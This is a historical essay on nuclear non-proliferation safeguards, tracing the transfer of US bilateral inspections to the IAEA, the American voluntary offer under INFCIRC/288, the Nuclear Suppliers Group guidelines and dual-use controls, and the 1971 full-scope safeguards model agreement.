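Israel was a harder case. Its 1955 agreement initially ran for five years, after which the United States would extend it only for short periods. Seaborg told the Joint Committee that this was because "we were trying to convince the country involved" to let the IAEA inspect.

In August 1964 the United States extended its agreement with Israel by just nine months. Israel planned to let the agreement expire the following April and then buy its fuel through the IAEA, which would have meant IAEA inspections. In December Israel asked to keep buying directly from the United States, but still offered to accept IAEA safeguards. The United States had no objection, since it would get the inspection it wanted either way, and extended the agreement by ten years, to April 1975.

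The amendment also addressed the risk that Israel might accept the ten years and then delay the handover. It required the two governments to promptly ask the IAEA to take over safeguards. If they could not agree on the terms of the trilateral agreement, either government could end the whole arrangement. Israel would then have to return, if asked, all the enriched uranium and other special nuclear material it had received, and the United States would pay for it at current US domestic prices.

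The Israeli press had suggested in 1964 that the United States was pressuring Israel to accept. When a committee member asked Thomas about this, he replied that pressure was "a difficult word to define" and that American negotiators had made "a very firm case".

American officials were blunter with Turkey, whose agreement was due to expire in June 1965. The United States gave Turkey one more year, but required it to decide by 31 January 1966 whether the arrangements for IAEA safeguards were acceptable. It warned in a formal note that it would not extend the agreement again without them. Officials told the committee that Turkey would have to return its nuclear material if the agreement lapsed. South Korea accepted the transfer of safeguards to the IAEA and immediately received a ten-year term.

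This worked well on countries that needed American fuel, but it applied only to what the United States had supplied. After ten years and five amendments, Israel had agreed to let the IAEA inspect the small reactor at Nahal Soreq, but the larger one in the Negev was no more open to inspectors than before.

### Unfriendly inspectors and trade secrets

According to its press, Israel feared that hostile IAEA officials would propose one unacceptable inspector after another, so that Israel would have to keep refusing them and would look as though it had something to hide.

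The IAEA's 1961 rules on inspectors gave governments a good deal of protection. No inspector could be assigned without the government's approval, which it could withdraw at any time, although the IAEA's head could take repeated refusals to the board. The government got at least a week's notice of ordinary inspections. It could choose where inspectors entered the country and which routes they took, and could send its own officials with them as long as this caused no undue delay. Refusing an inspector could still be embarrassing, and Smyth said the agency dealt with this by consulting governments informally before it proposed anyone. The 1965 revision made such consultation compulsory.

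These concessions made inspection easier to accept but probably easier to evade, since a week's notice gives a government time to hide evidence of violations. The exception was large reactors, which inspectors were supposed to be able to visit at any time. The agency had already tried surprise visits at an American power station that the United States had voluntarily opened to it. On the most recent visit, a single Argentine inspector arrived one morning without notice.

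Many governments also suspected that inspection would become a cover for commercial espionage, because reactors and fuel plants were among the most advanced industrial sites of the time and the inspectors were foreigners. The IAEA responded with confidentiality rules. Section 18 of the Japanese agreement barred it from sharing anything it learned outside its own staff without the consent of the government concerned. The 1965 rules also allowed it to pass information to its board, but only as far as the work required. An official who leaked information could lose his job. Smyth stressed that the restriction applied to routine reporting and did not limit what the agency could do if it discovered a violation.

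The same secrecy applied to the United States as the supplier. Representative Melvin Price asked whether it would receive a complete report on inspections in Israel, and Thomas replied, "That is not the intention." The United States had a permanent seat on the IAEA's board and would see whatever the board saw, which might be no more than a summary. The biggest thing it gave up was arguably the ability to decide for itself whether it was satisfied. The Atomic Energy Commission could do that when it carried out its own inspections, but after a transfer it had to rely largely on the IAEA's judgement.

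### From twelve agreements to the NPT

By April 1965 the United States had concluded trilateral agreements with twelve partners: Japan, Norway, Greece, Austria, the Philippines, Vietnam, Argentina, Portugal, Thailand, Iran, Taiwan (then listed as the Republic of China) and South Africa. Seaborg counted 20 partners that had agreed to IAEA safeguards. The other eight were five countries that had received American supplies through IAEA projects, plus Brazil, India and Israel, which had accepted in principle. The United States had 39 cooperation agreements at the end of 1964, so it had completed the handover for less than a third of them.

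The agency then had 11 inspectors, each of a different nationality, including one from the Soviet Union. By July it had 14. It had visited 20-odd facilities in 11 countries, though some of these visits only checked that a country had a proper record system before its agreement took effect. None of the countries were in the Soviet bloc. Nearly all the reactors were small, and Smyth told the committee that the real test would come over the next four or five years, when large power stations came under inspection.

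Fischer's figures for the following years include all the IAEA's safeguards agreements, whoever the supplier was. In June 1964 the agency had agreements with 11 states, covering 36 reactors. Six years later it had agreements with 32 states, covering 78 reactors, ten of which were power reactors, and four fuel plants, including two small reprocessing plants. Part of the growth came from Britain following the American policy. The safeguards budget rose from $354,000 in 1965 to about $1.27 million in 1970. The IAEA paid for inspections out of its own funds, and some members were already complaining in 1965 that this was an unfair burden.

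The NPT, with its full-scope safeguards, came into force in March 1970. It gave the IAEA a much bigger job and reopened the argument about Euratom. Euratom's five members without nuclear weapons would not ratify the treaty until they knew what inspections they would face. They wanted Euratom to do the work while the IAEA made spot checks, but the IAEA refused. Under a compromise signed in 1973, both organisations would inspect, with Euratom's inspectors spending more days at each plant than the IAEA's.

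Japan had been the IAEA's most cooperative customer, but it would not accept worse terms than the Europeans. It too delayed ratifying the treaty until it got a similar deal, which required it to build a national inspection system as effective and independent as Euratom's. The IAEA's negotiators maintained that the grounds for these special arrangements were purely technical and organisational, which Fischer calls "a convenient fiction". The agency agreed to the arrangements because it needed West Germany and Japan in the treaty.

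By then the IAEA had a decade of experience negotiating safeguards agreements and carrying out inspections, much of it at reactors the United States had supplied. When American officials began transferring their bilateral safeguards to the agency, they saw its inspections as a stopgap until governments could agree on disarmament. They did not foresee that IAEA inspection would become the means of verifying a treaty like the NPT.

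## The American offer to open its own civilian reactors to inspection

The United States opened its own reactors to inspection in two steps. In 1962 it let the IAEA practise inspections on four small reactors, and two years later it added a large one. In December 1967, President Johnson offered to open nearly all the country's civilian nuclear plants, because West Germany, Japan and others were objecting to the NPT. People confused the two steps even at the time. *Nuclear Treaty Appeals* (1967), in the New Zealand newspaper the Press, reported Washington officials as saying that the United States had never before publicly offered its nuclear facilities for inspection, although IAEA inspectors had been visiting American reactors for five years.

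### A field laboratory for inspectors

The United States made its first offer in September 1960, while the IAEA's members were still arguing over the agency's first safeguards rules. A progress report circulated by the National Security Council's executive secretary (*Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*) gives two reasons for the offer. The reactors would serve as a "field laboratory" for the agency's procedures, and opening them would show other governments that international inspection was not an unwarranted infringement of sovereignty.

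The agreement took effect on 1 June 1962. Two of the four reactors were research reactors at Brookhaven, producing 20 and 3 megawatts of heat. The others were a 40-megawatt experimental power reactor at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois and a small 45.5-megawatt power station at Piqua, Ohio. According to the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement for the Application of Agency Safeguards* (1962), inspectors could visit the larger Brookhaven reactor at any time, the Argonne reactor up to four times a year and the other two up to twice a year.

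The United States promised not to use the reactors, or any plutonium they made, for military purposes, but only while the agreement lasted, which was one year for the Argonne reactor and two years for the rest. The safeguards on the plutonium ended with the agreement. America's customers had stricter terms, since the Atomic Energy Commission held that their obligations continued after their agreements ended.

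Inspectors could learn little about power stations from reactors this small. In 1964, once the IAEA had rules for large reactors, the United States added the Yankee plant at Rowe, Massachusetts. By then the Argonne reactor was no longer included. The Commission owned the first four reactors, but Yankee was privately owned. Twelve American companies had invested $57 million in it, according to *Atomic Plant to Be Under International Control* (1964). It produced 600 megawatts of heat and could make over 100 kg of plutonium a year. The IAEA now defines a significant quantity of plutonium as 8 kg, so Yankee could make more than twelve significant quantities a year.

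The new agreement (IAEA, *The Text of the Agreement for the Application of Agency Safeguards*, 1964) ran for five years from 1 August 1964. It let the agency station inspectors in the United States and send them to Yankee without notice. By late April 1965 inspectors had visited Yankee three times, twice without warning the government or the plant's managers. That May, the Commission reported in a letter to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that there had been another 20 inspections at the four smaller reactors since 1962. American safeguards staff usually accompanied the inspectors, partly to learn how they worked.

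These visits showed that inspectors could arrive unannounced at a working commercial plant, and they gave a very new inspectorate some practice on a reactor of the size that would soon matter for inspections abroad. They could not show whether inspectors would catch a government that was trying to cheat, because nobody seriously expected the United States to divert plutonium from a power station in Massachusetts.

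Other governments were slower to follow the example. In April 1965 Representative Bates asked which other countries had volunteered their reactors. None had, although the United States had asked them to. The Commission's Myron Kratzer could say only that several were interested, and Bates said he would like "a little quid pro quo".

### Why West Germany and Japan objected to the NPT

In 1967 Japan and the non-nuclear-weapon members of the European Community objected that the draft NPT exempted the nuclear-weapon states from safeguards. The State Department's account, *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy*, describes their complaint as mainly commercial. They thought inspections would make their plants less efficient and expose industrial secrets to IAEA staff, while their American and British competitors would have neither problem. A Defense Department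 summary, *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, adds that they expected to pay for safeguards while the nuclear-weapon states paid nothing.

West Germany's foreign minister, Willy Brandt, discussed safeguards and industrial espionage in Washington in February 1967, according to a list of diplomatic contacts at the National Security Archive. West Germany and Japan objected to a treaty that would make inspection compulsory for them but exempt their largest competitors. They did not object to inspection itself, since West Germany already had Euratom inspectors and Japan had IAEA ones.

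Negotiators tried and failed to write some inspection of the nuclear-weapon states into the treaty itself. The Soviet Union had consistently refused to let foreign inspectors onto its territory, which probably ruled out any clause binding all five. A voluntary American offer did not need Soviet consent, and Adrian Fisher, the acting head of the US arms control agency, had already raised the idea with the Secretary of State. Fisher wrote in *Memorandum From the Acting Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* that offering to invite the IAEA in would help overcome allied fears about espionage and interference.

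Johnson made the offer on 2 December 1967, the twenty-fifth anniversary of the first controlled nuclear chain reaction. He said the United States was not asking any country to accept safeguards that it was unwilling to accept itself. Once safeguards applied under the treaty, the IAEA would be able to inspect all American nuclear activities, "excluding only those with direct national security significance". According to The Press, the offer covered more than 80 reactors and left out only six, all in military establishments. Britain announced a similar offer two days later.

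### Who would pay

The IAEA could not afford to inspect every facility covered by the American and British offers. When nearly 50 governments met from 1970 to work out the safeguards agreements that the NPT required, they found that the two countries had as many eligible facilities as all the non-nuclear-weapon states combined. Inspecting them all would have doubled the safeguards budget to monitor material in two countries that already had nuclear weapons.

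Australia proposed a cheaper approach, in which the IAEA would fully inspect only those American and British plants that were of advanced design or sensitive in terms of international competition, and do less at the rest. Italy, Japan and West Germany all endorsed it. Their support suggests that their interest in the offers was largely commercial, since the plan left most American reactors alone and concentrated on their own companies' competitors.

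The IAEA's board approved the American agreement in September 1976, and the two sides signed it on 18 November 1977. The Senate consented unanimously in July 1980, and the agreement came into force on 9 December that year, thirteen years after Johnson's speech. Its IAEA document number is INFCIRC/288.

### How the agreement works

The United States gives the IAEA a list of facilities that have no direct national security significance, and alone decides what goes on it. The IAEA alone chooses which of the listed facilities to inspect, but it must avoid treating similar American companies differently. Its inspections must follow the same procedures it uses at similar plants in non-nuclear-weapon states. Without that rule, the agreement could not have addressed the complaint about unequal burdens.

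A protocol to the agreement created a second category with lighter requirements. Plants that the IAEA selects for it submit design information, keep accounts and file reports. Inspectors may visit to check the design information but do not make routine inspections. Australia and others had wanted every eligible plant to meet at least these requirements. The IAEA feared that the paperwork would overwhelm its staff, so it got the right to choose how many plants had to report.

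Under INFCIRC/288, the United States can withdraw facilities and material from inspection at almost any point. It may take a facility off the list if the facility becomes associated with national security work, and it may move nuclear material from a listed plant to an unlisted one. The agreement does not limit what the government then does with the material, whereas the 1962 and 1964 agreements included a promise of peaceful use. Inspectors check only that any material withdrawn from an inspected plant was withdrawn as the agreement allows, and the agreement allows the US government to withdraw material for weapons.

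Under the agreement, if the United States considers some design information particularly sensitive, IAEA staff have to examine it on American premises and cannot insist on taking a copy to Vienna.

### Listed plants and inspected plants

The list has always been far longer than the IAEA's inspection schedule.

| Period | Facilities on the American list | Facilities under regular inspection |
|---|---|---|
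| 1981 | over 200 | 3 at first: two power reactors and a fuel fabrication plant |
| Early 2000s | over 250 | 4, all holding material from weapons stocks or from abroad |
| 2017 | about 300 | 1, a plutonium store in South Carolina |

The 1981 figures come from the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, and those for the early 2000s come from DTIRP. The 2017 figures come from White-Horton and Lane's *IAEA Domestic Inspections in the US*.

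Until 1988 the IAEA moved its inspectors about every two years to a different fuel fabrication plant and two different power reactors. This spread the burden, and by the end of 1984 every commercial American plant making fuel for power reactors had come under either inspection or the reporting protocol. From 1983 to 1985 inspectors also visited a centrifuge enrichment plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, where they could enter the centrifuge halls without notice. White-Horton and Lane count 209 inspections at 14 facilities between 1981 and 1990.

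The IAEA selected no American facilities for inspection from 1990 to 1993 for lack of money. Inspections resumed in 1994, with the United States reimbursing the agency. Their new purpose was to carry out President Clinton's September 1993 pledge to put nuclear material no longer needed for defence under IAEA safeguards. By 2017 inspectors had made over 600 visits to five Energy Department facilities, mostly to check stored plutonium and highly enriched uranium.

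Inspectors have visited commercial plants much less often. White-Horton and Lane mention one visit in 2014 and another in 2015 to a uranium enrichment plant in New Mexico. The latest figures, from December 2020, are in *U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American civilian plants. The IAEA had inspected twelve of the more than 250 licensed facilities that had appeared on the list since the agreement began. Four facilities were sending it accounting reports.

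### The other nuclear-weapon states

All the other nuclear-weapon states eventually concluded similar agreements, called voluntary offers. Britain's, which also involved Euratom, came into force in 1978 and was about as broad as the American one. The European Commission (1979) expected it to produce safeguards in Britain similar to those in other states where conditions were similar. France followed in 1981, the Soviet Union in 1985 and China in 1989. These three offered only a selection of their civilian plants and material, while the United States and Britain had offered everything civilian except what touched on national security. Still, by 1985 the Soviet Union had given up its blanket refusal to admit inspectors.

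### Whether the offer achieved anything

Inspecting a country that openly makes nuclear weapons is a waste of inspectors if the aim is to detect a secret bomb programme. The United States has a separate military stockpile that inspectors never see, and it is free to take material back from the plants they do see. A clean inspection report on a fuel plant in South Carolina gives no information about the stockpile or about what happens to material after it is withdrawn. The IAEA's budget was also limited, so before 1994 a visit to an American reactor used money that the agency could have spent in a country where diversion was a real possibility.

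The agreement's preamble gives its purpose as encouraging states to join the NPT by showing them that safeguards would not put them at a commercial disadvantage. It does not claim to prevent diversion. By that standard, the first decade was a partial success. American fuel manufacturers, which competed for foreign orders, all had to deal with the IAEA in some form, but the owner of an American power reactor would probably never meet an inspector, while a reactor owner in Japan could expect to. Since 1990, the sharing of commercial burdens has almost ended. According to DTIRP, in the early 2000s the IAEA made over 2,000 inspections a year in non-nuclear-weapon states and roughly 50 in the United States, where it visited four sites monthly.

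The later inspections of surplus weapons material do verify that the material is still in storage or has gone where the United States said it would. Nobody had planned for this use in 1967, and it was possible because the agreement already existed.

It is harder to say whether the offer changed any state's decision to join the treaty. The Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation calls the American and British offers "instrumental" in winning over key industrialised countries, and says West Germany and Japan publicly stressed the offers' importance. But the bureau is assessing its own government's diplomacy, and the two allies had reason to praise a concession that would help them defend the treaty at home.

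The timing suggests that the offer had a smaller effect. West Germany joined the NPT in 1975 and Japan in 1976, both more than seven years after Johnson's speech, and they spent much of that time holding out over how the IAEA would inspect their own plants. West Germany also had concerns that inspecting American reactors could not have settled. An American telegram at the National Security Archive lists eight German problems with the draft treaty, including nuclear blackmail and the treaty's duration. Still, both countries joined before the United States signed its inspection agreement, so they were willing to rely on a promise. The offer probably removed one serious objection and made it easier for their governments to sign, but it did not by itself bring either country into the treaty.

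## How supplier states tried to agree on common conditions

In February 1965, the Atomic Energy Commission's staff warned that competition among suppliers threatened the whole safeguards system. Each supplier had a reason to relax its terms to win orders, even if all of them preferred inspections for every buyer.

A common rule would remove the temptation, but the suppliers first had to agree on which goods it covered. The staff paper, printed in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's hearings, called this a major and continuing problem. Copper wire, concrete, and nuts and bolts may end up in a reactor, but no supplier could demand inspections in return for selling them. Governments had to separate such goods from those whose sale should "trigger" safeguards, and they were still arguing in the 1990s about where to draw the line.

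### Early talks among Western suppliers

The United States began trying to get supplier states to agree on common safeguards conditions in the late 1950s, but uranium was an early difficulty. American officials approached South Africa in 1957 about safeguards on raw materials, but South Africa opposed them for its natural uranium exports. France was reluctant as a buyer. In talks that year about Canadian uranium, it offered to accept Canadian controls if it could pay less than the price of uranium sold without safeguards. Canada refused.

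Five governments discussed common supply conditions in London in early 1959. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart 2025), a history based largely on British archives, describes a series of secret meetings of what became known as the Western Suppliers Group. The United States organised the first meeting after India, which already had a Canadian research reactor without safeguards, began looking for a power reactor. The members came to see the problem similarly, but France insisted on deciding its exports case by case. In April 1965 Seaborg could tell Congress only that suppliers had recently discussed whether others might put their future sales under IAEA safeguards "wherever practicable".

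### The Zangger Committee's trigger list

The NPT made requiring safeguards a legal duty for its members. Article III.2 forbids them to supply a non-nuclear-weapon state with nuclear material, or with equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce it, unless safeguards apply. The treaty does not list this equipment, so in 1971 some members set up a committee in Vienna to list it, chaired by a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger.

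The committee finished its first trigger list in 1974. To buy anything on it, a country outside the NPT had to promise not to use the item for a nuclear explosion and to accept IAEA safeguards on the item and any material made with it. The buyer could re-export the item only to a country that accepted the same terms. In *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, Strulak (1993), a Polish diplomat who chaired one of the suppliers' later meetings, considers this the first major agreement on rules for nuclear exports.

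France had not joined the NPT, so it did not belong to the committee. Charles Van Doren, an American official, told the British that the link with the treaty made the committee's approach unacceptable to France, and that leaving the treaty out might have been wiser. As long as France stayed outside, a buyer who disliked the committee's terms still had a major supplier to turn to.

### The London meetings

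After India's nuclear explosion in May 1974, US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and his planning staff came up with the idea of a new suppliers' meeting that would include France. To improve the chances of agreement, the United States invited only Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union and West Germany. The seven countries met in London from 1975 and became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). France warned at the outset that it would not agree to create any institution to formalise the results.

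The seven quickly agreed on a list of goods and most of the conditions, but not on whether a buyer should have to accept full-scope safeguards. According to Stewart, Britain believed before the September 1975 meeting that four of the seven were in favour and that two more would go along if France did. France refused, and its officials said they had already moved away from de Gaulle's policy of national independence. They were willing to harmonise rules so that no supplier gained a commercial advantage, but they did not want a nuclear version of CoCom, the body in which Western allies could veto one another's exports to the Soviet bloc.

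That August, Britain had explored a way round the French position. Under this idea, which officials called "contamination", any plant that safeguarded material passed through would come under safeguards. If a country put American uranium through its own reprocessing plant, for example, inspectors would gain access to that plant. The officials expected France to find this almost as unattractive as full-scope safeguards, and hoped it would then accept a compromise that required full-scope safeguards only for buyers of sensitive technology. The group adopted neither contamination nor the compromise, and in late November France agreed to guidelines without full-scope safeguards.

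Eight more countries joined in 1976 and 1977: Belgium, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Sweden and Switzerland. The members considered Australia because of its uranium but did not invite it, since they would then have had to invite South Africa, Niger and Gabon too.

### What the 1978 guidelines required

Instead of signing a treaty, each of the fifteen governments wrote to the IAEA in January 1978 that it had decided to follow the same guidelines. The agency published the letters and the guidelines in February as INFCIRC/254, *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines* (1978). The governments wrote of the need to remove safeguards "from the field of commercial competition". Belgium, Japan and Switzerland added that they did not yet have the laws to apply the rules on technology in full.

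The guidelines cover sales to any non-nuclear-weapon state, whether or not it belongs to the NPT.

| Subject | Condition of sale |
|---|---|
| Use | The buyer's government formally rules out any nuclear explosive device |
| Safeguards | IAEA safeguards cover the listed item |
| Physical protection | Supplier and buyer agree on how to guard the material, most strictly for 2 kg or more of plutonium or 5 kg or more of uranium-235 in high enriched uranium |
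| Enrichment plants | The buyer does not enrich above 20 per cent without the supplier's consent |
| Resale | The next buyer gives the same assurances; the first supplier must also consent to resale of sensitive plants and technology, heavy water or weapons-usable material |
| Reprocessing and storage of weapons-usable material | Supplier and buyer agree on arrangements "whenever appropriate and practicable" |

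The trigger list includes reactors able to make more than 100 grams of plutonium a year, their pressure vessels and control rods, and fuel, enrichment and reprocessing plants. Some materials are covered only in large quantities, such as more than 30 tonnes of pure graphite supplied to one country in a year.

The guidelines restrict military use less than the American agreements of the 1960s did, because they rule out explosives but not other military purposes. They did close one loophole by ruling out "any" explosive, including one described as peaceful, as India had described its own. The guidelines are weakest on enrichment and reprocessing plants, the most dangerous items on the list. Suppliers were only to "exercise restraint" in selling them and to encourage buyers to share ownership with other countries.

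The guidelines also dealt with competition after a sale. If suppliers suspected a buyer of breaking its promises, they were to consult promptly, and in the meantime none was to undermine measures the others might take. In principle, this would keep a rival supplier from taking over the buyer's business while the others decided whether to cut the buyer off. Any change to the guidelines needed unanimous consent, so France, or any other member, could block either a loosening or a tightening of the rules.

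### Plants copied from transferred technology

A country that buys an enrichment plant also learns how to build one. Its engineers could use the supplier's drawings to build a second plant, which ordinary item-specific safeguards would not cover.

Paragraph 6 of the guidelines covers enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water plants. A buyer of such a plant, its critical parts or the technology must accept IAEA safeguards on any plant "of the same type" that it builds during an agreed period of at least 20 years. The period begins on the day the supplied plant starts up. If the supplier transferred only the technology, the period begins with the first plant of that type the buyer builds.

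For 20 years after a supplied plant starts up, there is a "conclusive presumption" that any plant of the same type the buyer opens uses the transferred technology, even if the buyer can show that its own engineers designed it. If a supplied centrifuge plant started up in 1985, every centrifuge plant that the buyer opened before 2005 would come under safeguards. The supplier therefore does not have to prove copying, which would be very hard when the knowledge is in people's heads. After the 20 years, the supplier can still identify a plant as a copy, but it can no longer rely on the presumption.

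"Same type" means the same basic process, so a buyer of one enrichment technology could develop a different one without triggering the clause. The clause also did not apply to anyone who obtained a design without an agreement. Pakistan had already done so in 1974, when the engineer A.Q. Khan gave it centrifuge designs from Urenco, a European enrichment company.

### The French and German sales

In March 1975, as the London talks were starting, West Germany was about to sell Brazil both enrichment and reprocessing technology. The United States asked it to wait until the suppliers had conferred. According to *Telegram 66020 From the Department of State to the Embassy*, West Germany replied that there was little prospect of a more comprehensive agreement among suppliers and that, in view of the "legitimate interests of our nuclear industry", the deal should not wait any longer. Going ahead with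 the sale would make such an agreement harder to reach.

West Germany and Brazil signed their nuclear agreement on 27 June 1975. *From Bonn with love* (Bandarra, 2021) describes a plan to build eight nuclear power plants over 15 years and transfer the full uranium cycle, including the experimental jet nozzle enrichment method. At about DM 12 billion, it was the largest single export in German history. The two countries concluded a safeguards agreement with the IAEA in February 1976.

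Brazil had turned to West Germany partly because changes in American fuel supply policy had convinced it that the United States was unreliable and was deliberately stalling Brazil's nuclear programme, according to the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington. The United States was no longer the only supplier, so Brazil, a large customer, could respond to tighter American terms by buying elsewhere.

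President Carter was determined to stop the deal. In January 1977 his vice-president, Walter Mondale, asked West Germany to suspend it for review, and both West Germany and Brazil reacted badly. The CIA thought Brazil would almost certainly not give up both technologies in response to incentives, diplomatic pressure or minor sanctions. The agreement was still in force fifty years later, according to the German broadcaster DW.

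Pressure was more effective against two French sales. South Korea depended on the United States for its defence and so had a great deal to lose, and in early 1976 it gave up its plan to buy a French reprocessing plant. In Pakistan's case, it was France that gave way. By January 1977 British officials thought the French had done all they could to show they were willing to cancel, and according to Stewart, France told Pakistan in March that it had decided to cancel. The United States had no comparable hold over Brazil, and the West German government had staked its credibility on completing Brazil's very valuable order.

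Cancelling Pakistan's plant closed off one source of plutonium technology. By then Pakistan was developing uranium enrichment, and it had working centrifuges by 1978.

### Thirteen years without a meeting

The NSG met in September 1977 to approve publication of the guidelines. A working group met once more in 1978, but the full group did not meet again until March 1991.

Stewart traces the pause in meetings mainly to France's refusal of full-scope safeguards. In June 1977 France said it would oppose further meetings, arguing that developing countries already distrusted the group. West Germany, Britain and the Soviet Union all wanted more meetings. The United States could have pressed harder, but Carter cared most about reprocessing and had launched the international fuel-cycle study that ended in 1980. Joseph Nye, the official in charge of non-proliferation policy, later told Stewart that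 the study had put off the full-scope question.

Strulak sees no single clear cause and does not blame France alone. He thinks commercial interest made some suppliers unwilling to go beyond the 1977 conditions, and he notes that attempts in the 1980s to reopen the full-scope question failed. By his dates, Japan did not require full-scope safeguards for its own exports until 1989, and West Germany did not until 1990, which supports his view. French policy was also less rigid than a flat veto. By May 1978 France was telling Britain that it would not block a meeting if there was a general wish for one. France was probably the main obstacle, but its refusal also made it easier for others to avoid a decision that would have cost them sales.

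Members kept applying the guidelines during these years, each through its own laws, and twelve more states adopted them. But nobody updated the NSG's trigger list. The older Zangger Committee revised its own list several times to add equipment for enrichment and reprocessing, and by 1990 its list was the more detailed of the two.

### Pakistan's inverters

Most of what Pakistan bought for its enrichment plant was on neither list. It looked for dual-use goods, which have both ordinary industrial and nuclear uses. One example was the inverter, a device that changes the frequency of an electricity supply. Lifts and many other machines use inverters, but a gas centrifuge needs one that supplies an unusually high frequency because it has to spin very fast.

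Britain knew as early as 1976 that Pakistan might be trying to buy inverters for centrifuges, and concluded that Pakistan was pursuing centrifuge enrichment. British officials called such goods "grey area" items. Treating every order as suspicious would damage British exports, but accepting any plausible explanation would let some goods reach a bomb programme.

In October 1978 an official at the Department of Trade reluctantly accepted that the only workable way to stop one pending sale was to put inverters under export control. He wanted other countries to do the same, since otherwise Pakistan could buy them elsewhere. Britain approached five governments whose firms it believed made suitable inverters: the United States, West Germany, the Netherlands, France and Switzerland. It identified another six whose firms might be able to make them. It did not approach a third group of countries that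 could have made them if they wished, which included the Soviet Union, China, India and Pakistan itself.

Some governments agreed to controls, but slowly and on differing terms. Stewart argues that if the NSG had kept meeting, it would probably have become a key forum for coordinating these controls. That is plausible for the 1980s, but less so for the first inverter purchases, because the group was still meeting when Britain first learned of them and its members had not seriously discussed dual-use controls. Even in 1978, Britain had reasons to avoid the group. The Soviet Union was a member, and British officials feared that Moscow would exploit the issue to draw Pakistan closer. France also preferred informal approaches. By then Pakistan already had centrifuges running, so even a prompt agreement would have come too late to prevent the program from starting.

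In 1981 Britain took a proposal for multilateral controls on centrifuge components to the Zangger Committee. But the committee could deal only with equipment specially designed for nuclear use, so it could do little about goods like inverters.

### The revival and the dual-use list

The NSG met again in The Hague in March 1991, and all 26 states that had adopted the guidelines took part. The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme had made action urgent, since many members had sold Iraq equipment used in the programme. But officials had known about the dual-use problem for years, and Strulak says suppliers were already moving towards tighter controls in late 1990. France had also changed its policy, and by March 1991 it was ready to accept full-scope safeguards. It joined the NPT in August 1992.

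A working group negotiated the dual-use rules in less than a year, and the members adopted them in Warsaw in April 1992, along with a full-scope safeguards condition for significant new nuclear exports. The dual-use list had about 65 entries. Suppliers promised not to export these goods for use in a nuclear explosive or an uninspected fuel cycle, or where there was an unacceptable risk of diversion to either. The supplier judged the buyer's record and stated purpose and could refuse a licence, but a buyer of a machine tool or an inverter did not have to open its factory to the IAEA.

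The members also agreed to meet at least once a year and to notify one another when they refused a licence. These notices could stop a refused buyer from buying elsewhere, but only if they arrived before another supplier had shipped the goods. Members soon complained of delays and decided to share the notices by computer.

### How many suppliers had to agree

The number of suppliers that had to agree depended on what the buyer needed. For reactors and reprocessing plants, seven governments were enough to start with in 1975, since they included the principal exporters. For inverters, at least a dozen had to agree, counting only the countries that Britain thought made them or might make them. The more ordinary the product, the more governments had to cooperate, and the more likely one of them was to be a rival or the buyer itself.

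Even with one member, France, holding out against full-scope safeguards, the suppliers adopted a trigger list, resale controls and the clause on copied plants, and several of them imposed full-scope safeguards on their own customers. But the group took more than sixteen years, from November 1975 to April 1992, to make full-scope safeguards a common condition, including about a year after France was ready to accept them.

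## From safeguards on the supplied item to safeguards on the whole country

The guidelines of the 1970s specified which goods suppliers could sell only under inspection, but a buyer could still keep its other plants closed to inspectors. Fischer writes that such safeguards, designed chiefly for single plants or batches of fuel, were "clearly inadequate to deter proliferation" after more countries had mastered nuclear technology.

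### What item-specific safeguards missed

A country with one inspected reactor and one uninspected reactor can run both with the same people. Under a 1963 agreement, the United States sold India the Tarapur power station and promised to share unclassified information about its design, construction and operation. When the IAEA took over the inspections, its inventory listed the reactors and their fuel but could not list what Indian engineers had learnt from them. The NSG's clause on copied plants dealt with this problem only for enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water plants, so a country could still build an ordinary reactor with skills gained on an imported one and keep inspectors out.

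Imported fuel could also help a weapons programme even if none of it was diverted. Suppose a country mines 100 tonnes of uranium a year. It has an inspected power reactor that needs 80 tonnes and an uninspected reactor for making plutonium.

| Tonnes of natural uranium a year | Without imports | With 80 tonnes imported under safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Mined at home | 100 | 100 |
| Home uranium used in the power reactor | 80 | 0 |
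| Home uranium free for the uninspected reactor | 20 | 100 |

The IAEA counts 10 tonnes of natural uranium as one significant quantity, so the imports raise the uranium available for weapons from two significant quantities a year to ten. Inspectors at the power reactor would find none of the imported fuel missing.

The argument depends on uranium being the bottleneck. If the uninspected reactor could burn only 20 tonnes a year, the other 80 tonnes would go unused. The argument is also weak for Tarapur, whose reactors ran on enriched uranium that India could not then make in quantity, so American fuel there directly replaced little uranium that India could have supplied itself.

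Full-scope safeguards address both problems because they cover the second reactor and the domestically mined uranium once it is pure enough to use as fuel.

### The model agreement of 1971

The NPT left the procedures for full-scope safeguards to later agreements. The governments that met in Vienna from 1970 wrote a model text, which the IAEA published in 1971 as INFCIRC/153.

The state sets up a national system to do the first round of accounting. The system measures nuclear material, records its movements and reports them to the IAEA, starting with a list of all the material the state has. The accounting excludes mines and ore mills. Each plant is divided into zones called material balance areas, and for each zone the operator calculates the same material balance that American inspectors used in the 1960s.

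The IAEA then has to reach its own conclusion from its own counts and measurements. Its inspectors can use the national system's work, and they have less to do when that system is good, but they cannot accept its figures without checking them.

The text also limits how much inspecting they may do. It allows 50 person-days of routine inspection a year for each reactor. For a plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, the ceiling is:

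person-days a year = 30 × √E

E is the plant's stock or yearly throughput, whichever is larger, measured in "effective kilograms", a unit in which a kilogram of plutonium counts as one. A plutonium plant with an E of 400 may receive up to 600 person-days of inspection, and one with an E of 1,600 may receive up to 1,200, so quadrupling the plutonium only doubles the maximum. The maximum for a plant of this type is always at least 450 person-days.

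On routine visits, inspectors go only to "strategic points". These are places, chosen in advance after a review of the plant's design, where they can get the information they need to follow the material. At a reactor, they might include the fresh-fuel store and the spent-fuel pool. This restriction suited countries such as West Germany and Japan, which worried about commercial espionage, but it also meant that inspectors could visit a site for years without entering the building next door.

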